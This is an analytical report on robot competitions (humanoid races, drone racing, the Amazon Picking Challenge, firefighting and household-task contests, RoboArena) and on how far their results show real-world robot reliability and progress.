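Fern may be underrating what the races add. Motors that run for 50 minutes without overheating would help a robot that lifts boxes all day, and Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi expects the cooling system to find industrial uses. A forecaster can reasonably raise an estimate of how durable and powerful humanoids' legs will be. But it would be a mistake to expect the same rate of progress in other skills, or even in next year's sprint, where another improvement like the last one would bring the 100 metres below three seconds.

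### Drones against human champions

The Beijing robots beat records that people had set elsewhere, on other days, but in drone racing, autonomous drones have competed directly against human champions on the same course. Racing drones are small four-rotor aircraft that fly through a series of gates at high speed. Human pilots steer them by remote control, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera.

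In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described an autonomous drone named Swift in *Nature*. It carried its camera and computer on board, and nobody sent it commands during a race. Swift raced three champion human pilots, including Alex Vanover, the 2019 winner of the Drone Racing League. Each race was three laps through seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human run.

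Swift's 15 wins in 25 races are limited evidence that it was the better racer, because a racer no better than its opponents would win at least 15 about 21% of the time. The ten losses are more informative. Swift hit its opponent in four, hit a gate in four, and was slower in two. It was the faster flyer but crashed often, and it could not recover from a crash, whereas human pilots sometimes can.

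Swift also benefited from preparation. The researchers set up the track in their own hall, gave the drone the positions of the gates, and refined its simulation with measurements from real flights there. The human pilots had a week to practise on the same track. But the drone could not have prepared for the exact path of an opponent trying to beat it.

In April 2025, autonomous drones raced outside the laboratory at a contest in Abu Dhabi, where an outside organiser set the course and ran the event. Fourteen autonomous teams entered. Delft University of Technology's team won with a drone that had a single forward-facing camera and reached about 96 km/h. The drone then beat human pilots in a knockout tournament, including three former world champions of the Drone Champions League.

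The drones succeeded for some of the same reasons as the runners. Their software learned largely in simulation, air behaves predictably enough to model, the drones can fly through gates without touching them, and success is measured by time. These races are better evidence about autonomy than a sprint in an empty lane because human pilots flew through the same gates and air at the same time. But a knockout race shows only who was faster that day, and neither event tested the drones on a course they had never seen.

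### The host's interest in the results

Beijing's government has an economic stake in the humanoid races. Jiang Guangzhi, who heads the city's economy and information technology bureau, told Yang and Li that Beijing was positioning humanoids as an "economic pillar". The city wants a cluster of robot companies worth hundreds of billions of yuan by 2027. China made about 14,000 of the 17,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025. *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (Ibrahim and Chan, 2026) discusses the new records alongside American bans on importing foreign humanoids.

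E-Town, which organised the half-marathons, also recruits and funds robot companies. It offered the 2026 winner industrial orders worth more than a million yuan. The city government co-organised the Games with China Media Group, the state broadcaster that owns CGTN, so one of the main sources of coverage was reporting on its own event.

The host also has a stake in the maker of one of the champions, Tiangong. According to Wenxuecity, an E-Town robotics company owns 14.29% of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, which makes the robot, and Jingcheng Electromechanical, part of a state-owned Beijing group, owns 28.57%. Tiangong won E-Town's half-marathon in 2025. It also took the 100-metre gold that summer, but only because of the 0.8 coefficient.

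Nothing suggests that the organisers chose the coefficient to benefit Tiangong. They published it more than a month before the race, it applied to every autonomous robot, and rewarding autonomy was a sensible aim. The 2026 half-marathon is better evidence of fair treatment, since Honor, from Shenzhen, took the top three places on E-Town's own course. Officials also used radio chips and pressure mats to time the robots automatically, which would make a false result hard to arrange.

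The host's influence is more likely to show in what it stages and publicises. Robots can now beat human records in sprints and half-marathons, and state media put those comparisons in their headlines. Failed runs get less attention. Yang and Li, for example, report a record completion rate without giving the number. The next race is on 18 April 2027, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026). If the organisers publish every robot's net time, battery swaps and interventions, including those of robots that drop out, outsiders will be able to see how the whole field is improving, as well as the winner.

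## Contests of useful manual work

Most useful manual work involves handling objects, which races do not require. The best-documented contest of such work is the Amazon Picking Challenge, which Amazon ran from 2015 to 2017. Robots had to take listed products from warehouse shelves without human help. Figures for Amazon's own picking robots are now public, so the contest, like the driverless car races, can be compared with what followed.

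### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Twenty-six teams took part in the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in Seattle. Each robot had 20 minutes to move 12 products from a shelf unit into a container, and the teams knew in advance the 25 products that might come up. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that the winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of its 12 items and one wrong item. The third-placed team picked only three. The 26 teams together picked 36 correct items, and half of the teams scored no points.

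In 2016 Amazon chose 16 finalists, put more clutter on the shelves and added a second task, stowing, in which robots moved products from a container to the shelves. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) describes how a team from Delft won both tasks. The team tied on points in picking and won that task only because it made its first pick 37 seconds sooner than its rival.

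In 2017 half the products in each run were new to the teams, who received them 45 minutes before the run. The winner was Cartman, an Australian robot that moves its gripper along straight rails, like a crane. Its team photographed each new product in seven poses and then retrained the robot's recognition software for about half an hour (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, *Cartman*, 2017).

| Year and task | Winner's result | Time | Items per hour |
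|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, picking | 10 of 12 | 20 min (the limit) | 30 |
| 2016, picking | 9 of 12 | 14 min 45 s | 37 |
| 2016, stowing | 11 of 12 | 7 min 10 s | 92 |
| 2017, stowing, then picking | 14 of 16, then all 9 available | 27 min | 51 |

A person picks about 400 items an hour with very few errors. The published speeds for the winning robots are about 30 an hour in 2015, 100 in 2016 and 120 in 2017, but these figures aren't comparable because they measure different things. Delft's 100 is close to its stowing speed, and its robot picked only 37 items an hour from the shelf. Cartman's 120 includes failed grasps as well as successful ones. Shelf picking got only slightly faster between 2015 and 2016, although the shelves were also harder to pick from in 2016.

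Morrison and colleagues also ran Cartman for 7.2 hours on a task like the final and reported every attempt. The robot succeeded in 622 of 863 grasps (72%), or about 86 successful grasps an hour. People had to step in 11 times, about once every 39 minutes. The team left out a mesh cup that Cartman couldn't grasp when it lay on its side, so the success rate is a little higher than it would have been with the cup included.

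Cartman succeeded in 63% of its grasp attempts in the final, while two rivals that finished well behind it managed 78% and 79%. Cartman won because it was good at detecting its own mistakes. Scales under the containers weighed each item as the robot lifted it, so the software could detect when the robot had picked up the wrong product or dropped one. In the long test, it recovered from 231 of 241 failures without help.

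### Why the picking robots failed

Many of the 2015 failures had mundane causes. One promising robot was assigned a shelf layout with a bottle of glue in the lower left corner, and while reaching for the bottle it wound its vacuum hose around its arm. Some teams changed their software at the last minute, and others forgot to model the lip of the shelf. The hall lights caused the Duke University team so much trouble that it taped an umbrella to the top of its robot.

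Delft's failures came from software that treated touching anything except the target as a collision to avoid. In a crowded bin, it rejected many possible grasps, whereas a person would push the other items aside. In Cartman's long test, 55% of the failed grasps happened even though the robot had identified the object correctly and could reach it. Faulty recognition caused another 28%. One product, a small flat pair of scissors, accounted for 40% of the failed grasps.

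The contest also made the job easier than it is in a warehouse. In 2015 the products stood side by side with space between them, whereas a human picker may face dozens of objects pressed together. If a product came in two kinds of packaging, teams could choose which to use. Most products had a surface that a suction cup could hold, so the robots could avoid much of the difficulty of gripping with fingers.

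The entrants were also a selected group. Of the 25 teams that answered a survey by Correll and colleagues, 21 were purely academic. Correll and colleagues, who included organisers and team leaders, suspect that companies stayed away because entrants had to publish their software and designs. If so, the best picking robots of 2015 may not have competed. Some researchers also objected that Amazon was steering publicly funded laboratories towards its own needs while investing very little.

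### Amazon's picking robots in 2026

Correll and colleagues believed in 2016 that existing or near-future technology could automate this kind of warehouse work, perhaps sooner than work in many other fields. A decade later, Amazon had more than a million robots, but most moved shelves and goods. Only a few thousand were arms that could pick up products or parcels. Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon's robotics business, gave these figures to Ars Technica in October 2026, according to the Chinese article *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (具身志, 2026).

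The Robin arm lifts parcels out of piles, Sparrow consolidates leftover stock, and Vulcan reaches into the highest and lowest compartments of a shelf so that workers don't have to climb ladders. Vulcan's job is the most similar to the contest task. From January to March 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 actual attempts, or 90.9%.

That figure leaves out about 19% of requests, which Vulcan passed to people because its software could not plan a pick. If the 5,157 attempts were all the remaining requests, Vulcan completed about 73% of the picks it received. Each pick it did not complete can require an extra trip by a mobile robot to carry the whole shelf to a human worker.

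Robots have done better at stowing than at picking. *Stow* (2025), Amazon's paper on a robot that packs products into fabric shelves, reports that the robot stowed 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. The comparison is fair because the mix of products and the fullness of the shelves affect both speeds. Stowing was also far easier than picking in the 2016 contest because, as Hernandez and colleagues explained, a robot emptying a container can start with whatever is on top, and it can push a product into a shelf without looking closely at what is behind it.

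The contest therefore gave a good idea of which job would be harder, but forecasters could not have predicted the timetable from it. It is also unclear how much the contest contributed to Amazon's robots, although one of Cartman's builders had joined Amazon by the time the team's paper appeared.

Amazon's own announcements have also been a poor guide. In October 2025 the company unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. According to an update dated 25 February 2026 at the top of the announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay but will keep using the technology behind it. Amazon still expects to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

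### The World Robot Summit assembly challenge

Sixteen teams competed in a factory assembly contest at the 2018 World Robot Summit in Japan. Their robots had to sort bolts, pulleys and other parts into trays, fit parts to a board, and assemble a belt drive, which is a motor unit of the kind found in printers and dishwashers. For the last task, the teams received some new parts only two hours before their run.

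*Robots Assembling Machines* (von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues, 2019) reports that no team completed any of the four tasks in full. Only FA.COM, a Japanese team, assembled the belt drive. It did so once, in 50 minutes and with seven restarts. Untrained people take six to eight minutes, or about four with some practice.

The next day, at an exhibition, FA.COM's robot assembled the same unit in under 20 minutes. The contest had let the team find out what went wrong, and the robot could then repeat a process that worked. Visitors who saw only the exhibition would have thought the system much more dependable than it had been the day before. A forecaster should consider both runs, because a factory would care about the repeatable 20 minutes but would also have to go through the 50-minute stage every time the product changed.

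Von Drigalski and colleagues, several of whom had competed, write that the knowledge teams build up "often dissipates after the end of the contest", because members leave the group and those who remain struggle to find somewhere to publish. They knew of only one team that had published an article about its system. Their survey gives this some support. Eight of the nine teams that replied had built their systems from scratch, although six of the nine had been in earlier competitions.

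On the other hand, all nine expected to keep using their systems, though teams that had already dismantled their robots may have been less likely to reply. If knowledge does scatter after a contest, the result shows what one group could do that week, and a factory that wanted the same ability a year later might find nobody able to supply it. Progress between contests would also be slower than the winners' skill suggests, because newcomers would spend months repeating old work.

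### The firefighting contest in Beijing

The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games held 21 work contests, including one in firefighting at a real Beijing fire station. The 2025 Games used a model room, so the two years' results are not comparable.

In the firefighting contest at the 2nd WHRG, each robot had 30 minutes to find two simulated hazardous substances in random places and send back pictures of them, close three open valves of different types, and then find an extinguisher and put out a fire that firefighters had lit. Sun (2026) reports in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* that 23 teams entered, and that 12 competed on Sunday 16 August, of which three finished.

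The course was a maze of waist-high white boards with piles of brick and wood in the way. According to Beijing Daily's *机器人关阀门扑明火* (2026), a robot could start a task only after the judges had passed the previous one, and it lost points for hitting a board. Most robots coped with the hazardous substances, which were labelled cardboard boxes, but the extinguisher was much harder. One robot crouched beside it, failed several times to grasp the handle, and then knocked it over, which ended the run.

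Rain and changing light outdoors also made it harder for the robots to recognise and handle objects. Yang Liqi of UniX AI, one of the three teams that finished, said that real situations often differ from the company's laboratory simulations, and that this was one reason several other teams had failed that morning.

UniX AI programmed its robot to try the extinguisher up to three times, in case an attempt failed, and to stop as soon as it saw white smoke. The robot's hand needed two attempts to line up with its target, and the whole run was slow by firefighters' standards. AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker that also finished, added a hook to its robot's wrist to lift the extinguisher, which was much heavier than most humanoid grippers can carry. The hook was a sensible solution, but AgiBot added it for an object it knew about beforehand.

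The amount of human help is less clear. Some team members used virtual-reality headsets to adjust their robots remotely shortly before their runs. The rules also allowed teleoperation during a run, though a teleoperated robot could earn at most half of the 300 points. Some operators complained that sunlight and flames made the headsets hard to use. Neither report gives the control method for the three finishers, so the 25% completion rate cannot be taken as a rate for autonomous robots.

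### Why chained tasks are harder

Each step in firefighting requires success at the one before. Suppose using an extinguisher takes five steps: find it, grip it, lift it, aim it and spray. As with the ten-step shirt, the chances of success multiply if the steps are otherwise independent. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time would then complete all five only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). To complete all five 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 98% of the time.

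Chains of steps also separate good robots from mediocre ones more quickly. If one robot gets each step right 90% of the time and another 99% of the time, both will probably succeed in a one-step contest, and spectators will learn very little about which is better. In a five-step contest, the first succeeds 59% of the time and the second 95%.

Retries can greatly improve these odds. If the robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time can safely retry each failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes all five steps 95% of the time. But the robot has to notice that it failed, and the failure has to leave the objects in a state it can handle. UniX AI's robot checked for smoke, much as Cartman checked its scales, but the robot that knocked the extinguisher over could not try again.

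The steps of a real task are not independent, so the chance of finishing can be lower or higher than multiplying the separate step rates would give. A clumsy grip lowers it by making the lift more likely to fail. A shared cause such as rain raises it, because the failures are concentrated in some runs and more of the others succeed from start to finish.

In a chained contest, a robot that fails one task also never attempts the later ones. A robot that got stuck at the valves in Beijing never reached the extinguisher, so its score doesn't show whether it could have used one. If the three tasks were equally hard, three finishers out of 12 would be consistent with a success rate of about 63% on each. Since most robots managed the first task, the rates for the other two were probably closer to 50%. The organisers could make these estimates unnecessary by publishing how many robots attempted and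 passed each task.

### Restaurants, hotels and factories

The other work contests at the Games tested everyday jobs. In the restaurant contest, a robot picked up a snack with tongs, put it in a microwave and turned the dial to five minutes. It could lose points for setting the dial more than a minute off or for spilling a drink. In the hotel contest, more than ten teams had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock rooms and make beds. *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (Zhang, 2026) also describes a separate contest for robot hands, with eight tasks that included assembling power tools, picking up beans with tweezers and connecting flexible cables.

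These tasks are probably realistic, because the organisers consulted businesses and emergency services before designing them. They based one set on the work of supermarket staff who restock shelves at night. In all the work contests, organisers gave full marks for tasks done autonomously and half marks for tasks done by remote control.

But published results are scarce. Zhang gives no completion rates for the restaurant, hotel or factory contests. The Beijing government's closing summary, *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026), says that "many robots" could autonomously arrange nameplates, print documents and shred paper in the office contest, but gives no number. It also describes a contest in which robots had 30 minutes to connect and disconnect chargers for three cars, but gives no success rate.

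Without those numbers, it is hard to accept the view of Liu Weiliang, deputy head of Beijing's economy and information technology bureau, that performance on the field is itself evidence of "commercial viability". A hotel manager would want to know how many beds the robots made properly in 30 minutes and how often a person had to help them. Zhao Weidong, of the Games' organising committee, was more cautious and told Sun that many of the simulations "may still be at an early stage".

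Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, sells humanoids and so has less reason than most to understate what they can do. He told Xinhua that, with enough training data, their success rates in controlled settings can approach 100%, but can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. He expects a breakthrough when a robot in an unfamiliar place can do about 80% of everyday tasks from simple instructions, perhaps within two to three years and within ten at the latest. Even then, if the robot had an independent 80% chance of success at each task, it would complete five in a row only about a third of the time.

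### The same Games, two different impressions

The Tiangong team's firefighting robot completed only one of its three tasks at the same Games where a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. Another Tiangong robot, the Omni, won a 400-metre race there in 45.66 seconds, according to the Beijing government.

While the sprinters ran on a predictable indoor track, the firefighting robots worked outdoors in the rain, where they had to recognise things, walk or roll around obstacles, and use their hands on objects of different shapes. Some had wheels instead of feet, so the contest did not require the running ability that made the sprinters famous. An error of a few centimetres hardly matters to a robot running in the middle of a lane, but it is enough to make a robot miss the handle of an extinguisher.

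The firefighting result is a better guide to useful work than the sprint, because most jobs involve several steps and unfamiliar conditions. A forecaster who saw only the sprint would probably conclude that humanoids had overtaken people in physical ability, while the firefighting result alone might suggest that they were barely useful. The firefighting result is statistically weaker, however, because it comes from 12 runs on one wet day.

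### The AgiBot World Challenge

In most of these contests, each team brought its own machine, so a good result could come from a better hand or from better software. AgiBot removed part of that ambiguity in its 2026 contest by having all the finalists use the same humanoid, its G2. According to eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (2026), 526 teams from 27 countries entered. They trained their software on AgiBot's data and tested it in AgiBot's simulator, and the finalists then met in Vienna.

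The contest had one track for carrying out instructions and another for predicting how a robot's actions would change its surroundings. A team from the phone maker vivo won the first track, and a joint team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a mapping laboratory, Amap CV Lab, won the second. More than 100 teams, roughly one in five, did better than AgiBot's baseline.

In one test, held in a supermarket, robots had to move through the aisles, find products in random positions, pick them up and put them somewhere else, and deal with failed grasps and dropped objects. The teams' software sent commands to the robots remotely through programming interfaces, but an organiser would still have to check that nobody was steering them with a joystick.

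As in RoboCup's Middle Division, the teams all used the same type of robot, so the ranking is good evidence about which software worked best on a G2, but the same program might do worse on another maker's robot. Teams also had to qualify in simulation, so one whose software worked well on real robots but scored badly in the simulator would never have reached Vienna. AgiBot supplied the data, the simulator and the robot, so the contest was also a way to get hundreds of research groups used to its products.

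### The skills challenge in Ma'anshan

The newest of these contests opened on 5 December 2026 in Ma'anshan, a city in eastern China. Xinhua's *2026 Real-World Skills Challenge for Humanoid Robots and Embodied AI opens* (2026) reports more than 100 teams and 13 events in logistics, manufacturing, service, safety, and culture and sports. Robots sorted goods, folded towels, took drinks from shelves and pushed memory sticks into place. They also played table tennis and had a tug-of-war, which are closer to the races than to paid work.

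A day later, Xinhua's *Out of the lab! 100+ teams test robots in 13 real-world tasks* (2026) contrasted the contest with controlled laboratory tests and named messy space, lighting and height limits as difficulties for the robots. Xinhua's early coverage gave no scores or completion rates. According to its Chinese-language report, the city government was one of the organisers, and the venue was the city's sports and exhibition centre. The robots therefore worked in a hall, with shelves and tables that the organisers had set up. This is easier than working in a fire station's yard in the rain, but harder than working in a team's own laboratory, because the team did not choose the room.

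## Repeated trials and records from working robots

Most contests give each robot one run or count the best of a few, which is too few to measure reliability. To measure a success rate, researchers have to run the same task many times under rules they set beforehand. Companies with robots at customers' sites record far more attempts than any laboratory, but they don't hold the conditions constant.

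### How a careful trial works

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new program folds shirts better than its old one on the same robot arm. It first fixes the starting conditions, such as which shirts it uses, where they lie, how crumpled they are and how bright the lighting is. It also decides in advance how many trials to run and what counts as a proper fold.

Running the old and new programs in random order spreads the effects of warm motors, a worn gripper or low sunlight over both. If the old program runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, those effects will fall only on the new one. The person who lays out the shirts and judges the folds should not know which program is running, because someone who wants one program to do better can easily excuse a loose sleeve.

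The laboratory should then publish the success rate with an interval around it. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n trials, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the old program folds 30 shirts out of 50, its success rate is 60%, with an interval from 46% to 74%. If the new one folds 35 out of 50, its interval runs from 57% to 83%. The intervals overlap so much that the new program may be no better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 70%, the laboratory would need about 350 trials of each program. At five minutes per trial, including resetting the shirt, those 700 trials would take almost 60 hours.

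Simulated trials are much cheaper, but Paxton points out in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* that programmers have to get details such as friction and mass right for every object. There are also so many simulated tests that developers can choose the ones on which their program does best.

Even 350 real trials cover only one laboratory. Norton and Flynn call an experiment reproduced when a second laboratory tests the same program under the same conditions, and replicated when it tests a different program under those conditions. A laboratory that does both can compare the new program with its own results for the original.

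### RoboArena

Conditions are hard to match across laboratories, so one recent project matches them only within each pair of runs. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of seven robot-control programs at seven universities, all using the same model of robot arm with a two-fingered gripper.

A central server picks two programs at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator arranges any scene, writes an instruction, and runs both programs one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scores each program's progress from 0 to 100, says which one did better and explains why.

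To turn these choices into a ranking, statisticians often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each program an ability score θ. The probability that program A beats program B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

If A beats B three times out of four, their scores differ by about 1.1. If B also beats C three times out of four, the model predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten, even if nobody has compared them. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for task difficulty, because a task that both programs fail gives little evidence of which is better.

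The evaluators made 612 paired comparisons. After each one, they also tested the other five programs on the same task, and they used the resulting 4,284 runs to produce a reference ranking. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 runs per program. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

The comparison with the conventional test favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from RoboArena's own scenes and two-sevenths of the runs behind that ranking were RoboArena's paired runs. But 17 fixed tasks are plausibly too few to rank programs meant to work anywhere.

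The strongest program was built on a model from Physical Intelligence, whose co-founder Sergey Levine is one of the paper's authors. Evaluators at several universities did not know which program they were judging, which makes it much harder for anyone to favour one. In an ordinary company test without this safeguard, Levine's involvement would be a good reason to doubt the result.

RoboArena is more useful for ranking programs than for showing whether any of them is good enough to use, since the best of the seven could still fail most of the time. Evaluators sometimes gave two programs the same progress score but preferred the one that moved faster or more confidently, so the ranking partly reflects style. They also changed many things at once between scenes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them, such as lighting.

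### Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics

Benjie Holson, a former Google X roboticist, was disappointed by the first World Humanoid Robot Games because he thought people really wanted robots to do their chores. In September 2025 he set 15 household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and promised medals to the first robots to complete them. He filmed himself doing the tasks to set the times.

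To win, a team had to submit an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken. He chose tasks that he thought were beyond the robots of the time, since most had no sense of touch, had limited control of their fingers and were precise only to within one to three centimetres.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
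|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, with an easier start |
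| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

The table shows the results as of January 2026. IHMC, the Florida institute that came second in DARPA's 2015 rescue contest, won the first medal in October 2025 with a robot that got through the door in 18 seconds. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half.

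Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) appeared on 22 December, about three and a half months after the challenge. The company had solved ten of the tasks. Scientific American counts 11, probably because Physical Intelligence's robot also peeled an orange. The robot used a metal tool, which broke the rules, and the company did not count the attempt as a success.

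On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. The success rate could include some tasks they nearly always completed and others they rarely did. Understanding AI reports that the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks.

The engineers taught the robot each task by teleoperating it many times. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, and most tasks took less than nine hours. These figures leave out most of the preparation, because the model had already learned from a large amount of robot data. When Physical Intelligence gave the same task examples to an ordinary image-and-language model without that earlier training, it completed none of the tasks and got only 9% of the way through on average.

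The company also changed parts of Holson's set-up. It used stationary arms for some tasks, and its robot picked the key up from a table, although Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into its hand. The dress shirt task was physically impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with only cameras and simple grippers. He had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots had none, but a camera near the fingers could show the rubber and the bread deforming under pressure. He still warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He estimated that each step towards generalization takes about ten times as much data.

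### The harder second set

In January 2026, Holson published 15 more tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, sorting a poker hand, putting on a duvet cover, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. A robot is allowed 46 minutes for the duvet cover.

Readers had complained that the cleaning robots in the first round waved a sponge around without necessarily cleaning anything, so one new task requires a robot to wipe up ketchup without leaving residue. Holson also dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed, joking that getting companies to follow it was "level impossible". This makes it harder to judge how fast a robot works, though viewers can still estimate the playback speed of uncut footage from falling objects or people in the background.

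By September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. In late August, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that humanoids at the Beijing Games had struggled to hammer nails, a task also on Holson's list.

Teams did return to the first set of tasks. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports a claim by the Chinese robot maker Xingdong Era, also known as Robotera, that it beat Physical Intelligence at three tasks in April. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that Xingdong Era's robot peeled an orange by hand in 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's robot took 2 minutes 46 seconds with a tool. It also reports that Xingdong Era's robot used a key in 49 seconds,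 compared with 66 for Physical Intelligence's, and learned the sock task from 120 examples, compared with 176.

If the claim is right, the orange task has now been solved. But Machine Heart reports no success rates, and a fast time may be the best of many attempts. Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate is therefore more useful for judging reliability than Xingdong Era's faster times.

The amount of data needed to teach a robot a new task may also be falling quickly. In August 2026 two start-ups, Generalist and Skild AI, each announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. If these models work as well in strangers' homes as in the companies' demonstrations, Holson's estimate that each step takes ten times the data will soon look too pessimistic.

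### Between a video and a contest

A company that chooses its own task will pick one that its robot does well. Holson chose the tasks himself, and his fixed list also shows which ones nobody has completed. Anyone could see that nobody had hung up the dress shirt, whereas tasks that a company's robot can't do never appear in its videos. The lack of solutions to the second list is weaker evidence, since some companies may not have tried.

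The published success rate also reflects the failed attempts that a video leaves out. Holson's rules required only one good video, so a robot that succeeded once in fifty tries could have won a medal. Physical Intelligence chose to report that its robots failed nearly half the time.

The company that attempted Holson's challenge ran the trials in its own rooms, decided which attempts succeeded, and had months to prepare. In a contest, a referee would have dropped the keys into the robot's hand or recorded that the robot could not do the task as set. But a contest would probably have allowed only one or two runs, too few to show a 52% success rate. Holson's challenge therefore gave better evidence of reliability than most contests do, but its results were less independent of the company.

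### Contests that reward sharing

Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* that most contests leave teams to work in isolation, so they duplicate one another's work and share little. Von Drigalski and colleagues similarly found that most teams in the assembly contest in Japan had built their systems from scratch.

Serra and colleagues helped organise an alternative in Nancy, France, in November 2024, with 15 robots from European laboratories. Teams offered one another 90 software, data or hardware modules. A team that used another team's module to complete part of a task earned ten times the normal points and gave a quarter of those points to the module's developer.

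The teams mostly borrowed maps, furniture models and programs for recognising objects or speech, and rarely borrowed the software that controls a robot's joints, which depends on the particular machine. A breakthrough in recognition is therefore likely to spread to other companies' robots faster than one in movement.

The bonus made the scores harder to interpret. If a teleoperated step earned 30% as many points as an autonomous one, a team that used a borrowed module and an operator would still score 2.25 times as much as a rival that completed the step autonomously with its own software (0.3 × 10 × 0.75). Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may sometimes have favoured teleoperation. Teams also reported their own use of modules, and these reports were hard to check.

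The household part of the contest included a useful test of generalization. Each team chose the kitchen it felt most confident in, and in later tasks referees sent its robot to kitchens picked at random. Robots struggled with cabinets, drawers and dishwashers even in their chosen kitchens, and did worse in the others. Several teams resorted to teleoperation or human help. The scores counted the best of three attempts, which made the robots look more reliable than they were, as in DARPA's 2015 finals. The event took place a year before Physical Intelligence's results, so it is a poor guide to what the best robots can do now.

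### Testing robots in public places

Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* that contests fall short of real working conditions because they need structured, repeatable courses to compare teams fairly. They wanted tests that also covered safety, how robots treat passers-by, and whether the robots could be run economically. From 2023 to 2025, their expert panel followed three robots from controlled settings into public use. One recommended books in a library, one picked up litter in a park, and one swept a pedestrian underpass at a German railway station.

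The sweeper's results show why the second stage matters. In a closed-off part of the underpass, it removed all ten coffee spills and nine of ten pieces of paper. In the later public test, it spread the coffee around instead of cleaning it up. Its speed rose slightly, from 13.5 to 14.5 square metres a minute, so speed alone would have suggested an improvement.

The litter robot's count depended heavily on who did the counting. In a 41-minute run on a lawn in Munich, its own log recorded 219 items. The panel had scattered 23 cigarette butts and bottle caps, and the robot collected 16 of them. The log was much higher mainly because the robot also picked up litter that was already there, but also because its software mistook things like rotten leaves for cigarette butts.

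The log shows how much work the robot did in a real park, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because it doesn't record the litter the robot missed. The panel could count the seven misses because it knew what litter it had put down. Most of them happened because the robot steered around people and never reached the litter, which a test on an empty lawn would not have shown.

The study's samples are very small. The library robot's score rose from 35.7% to 43.2%, but each figure comes from a single conversation. Each robot's own developers proposed its measures, though the panel then revised them. Memmesheimer and colleagues concluded that testers should share a procedure for choosing and documenting measures, with safety always included, instead of applying the same measures to every robot. That would suit a customer who wants to know whether one robot can do one job, but it would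 make robots harder to compare than they are in contests.

### What only working robots show

In May 2026 a journalist from Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot in a pharmaceutical warehouse. It took boxes off a shelf one at a time and put them in a chute for delivery workers. Each box took around 40 seconds, a rate of about 90 an hour. Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast.

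The robot also needed training for each new product, which Galbot said took only five minutes. A warehouse with 3,000 products would need 250 hours of training at the start, and adding 50 products a month would take about four more hours each month. Neither a video of the robot picking up a box nor a contest with a fixed set of products would show this work. Understanding AI notes that the price of a robot has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work.

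Longer use also reveals problems such as overheating, which may not occur during a short event such as a dance routine. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that Unitree's G1 humanoid could work for five to 15 minutes before it needed ten minutes to cool down. Even working 15 minutes at a time, it would spend 40% of a shift cooling down.

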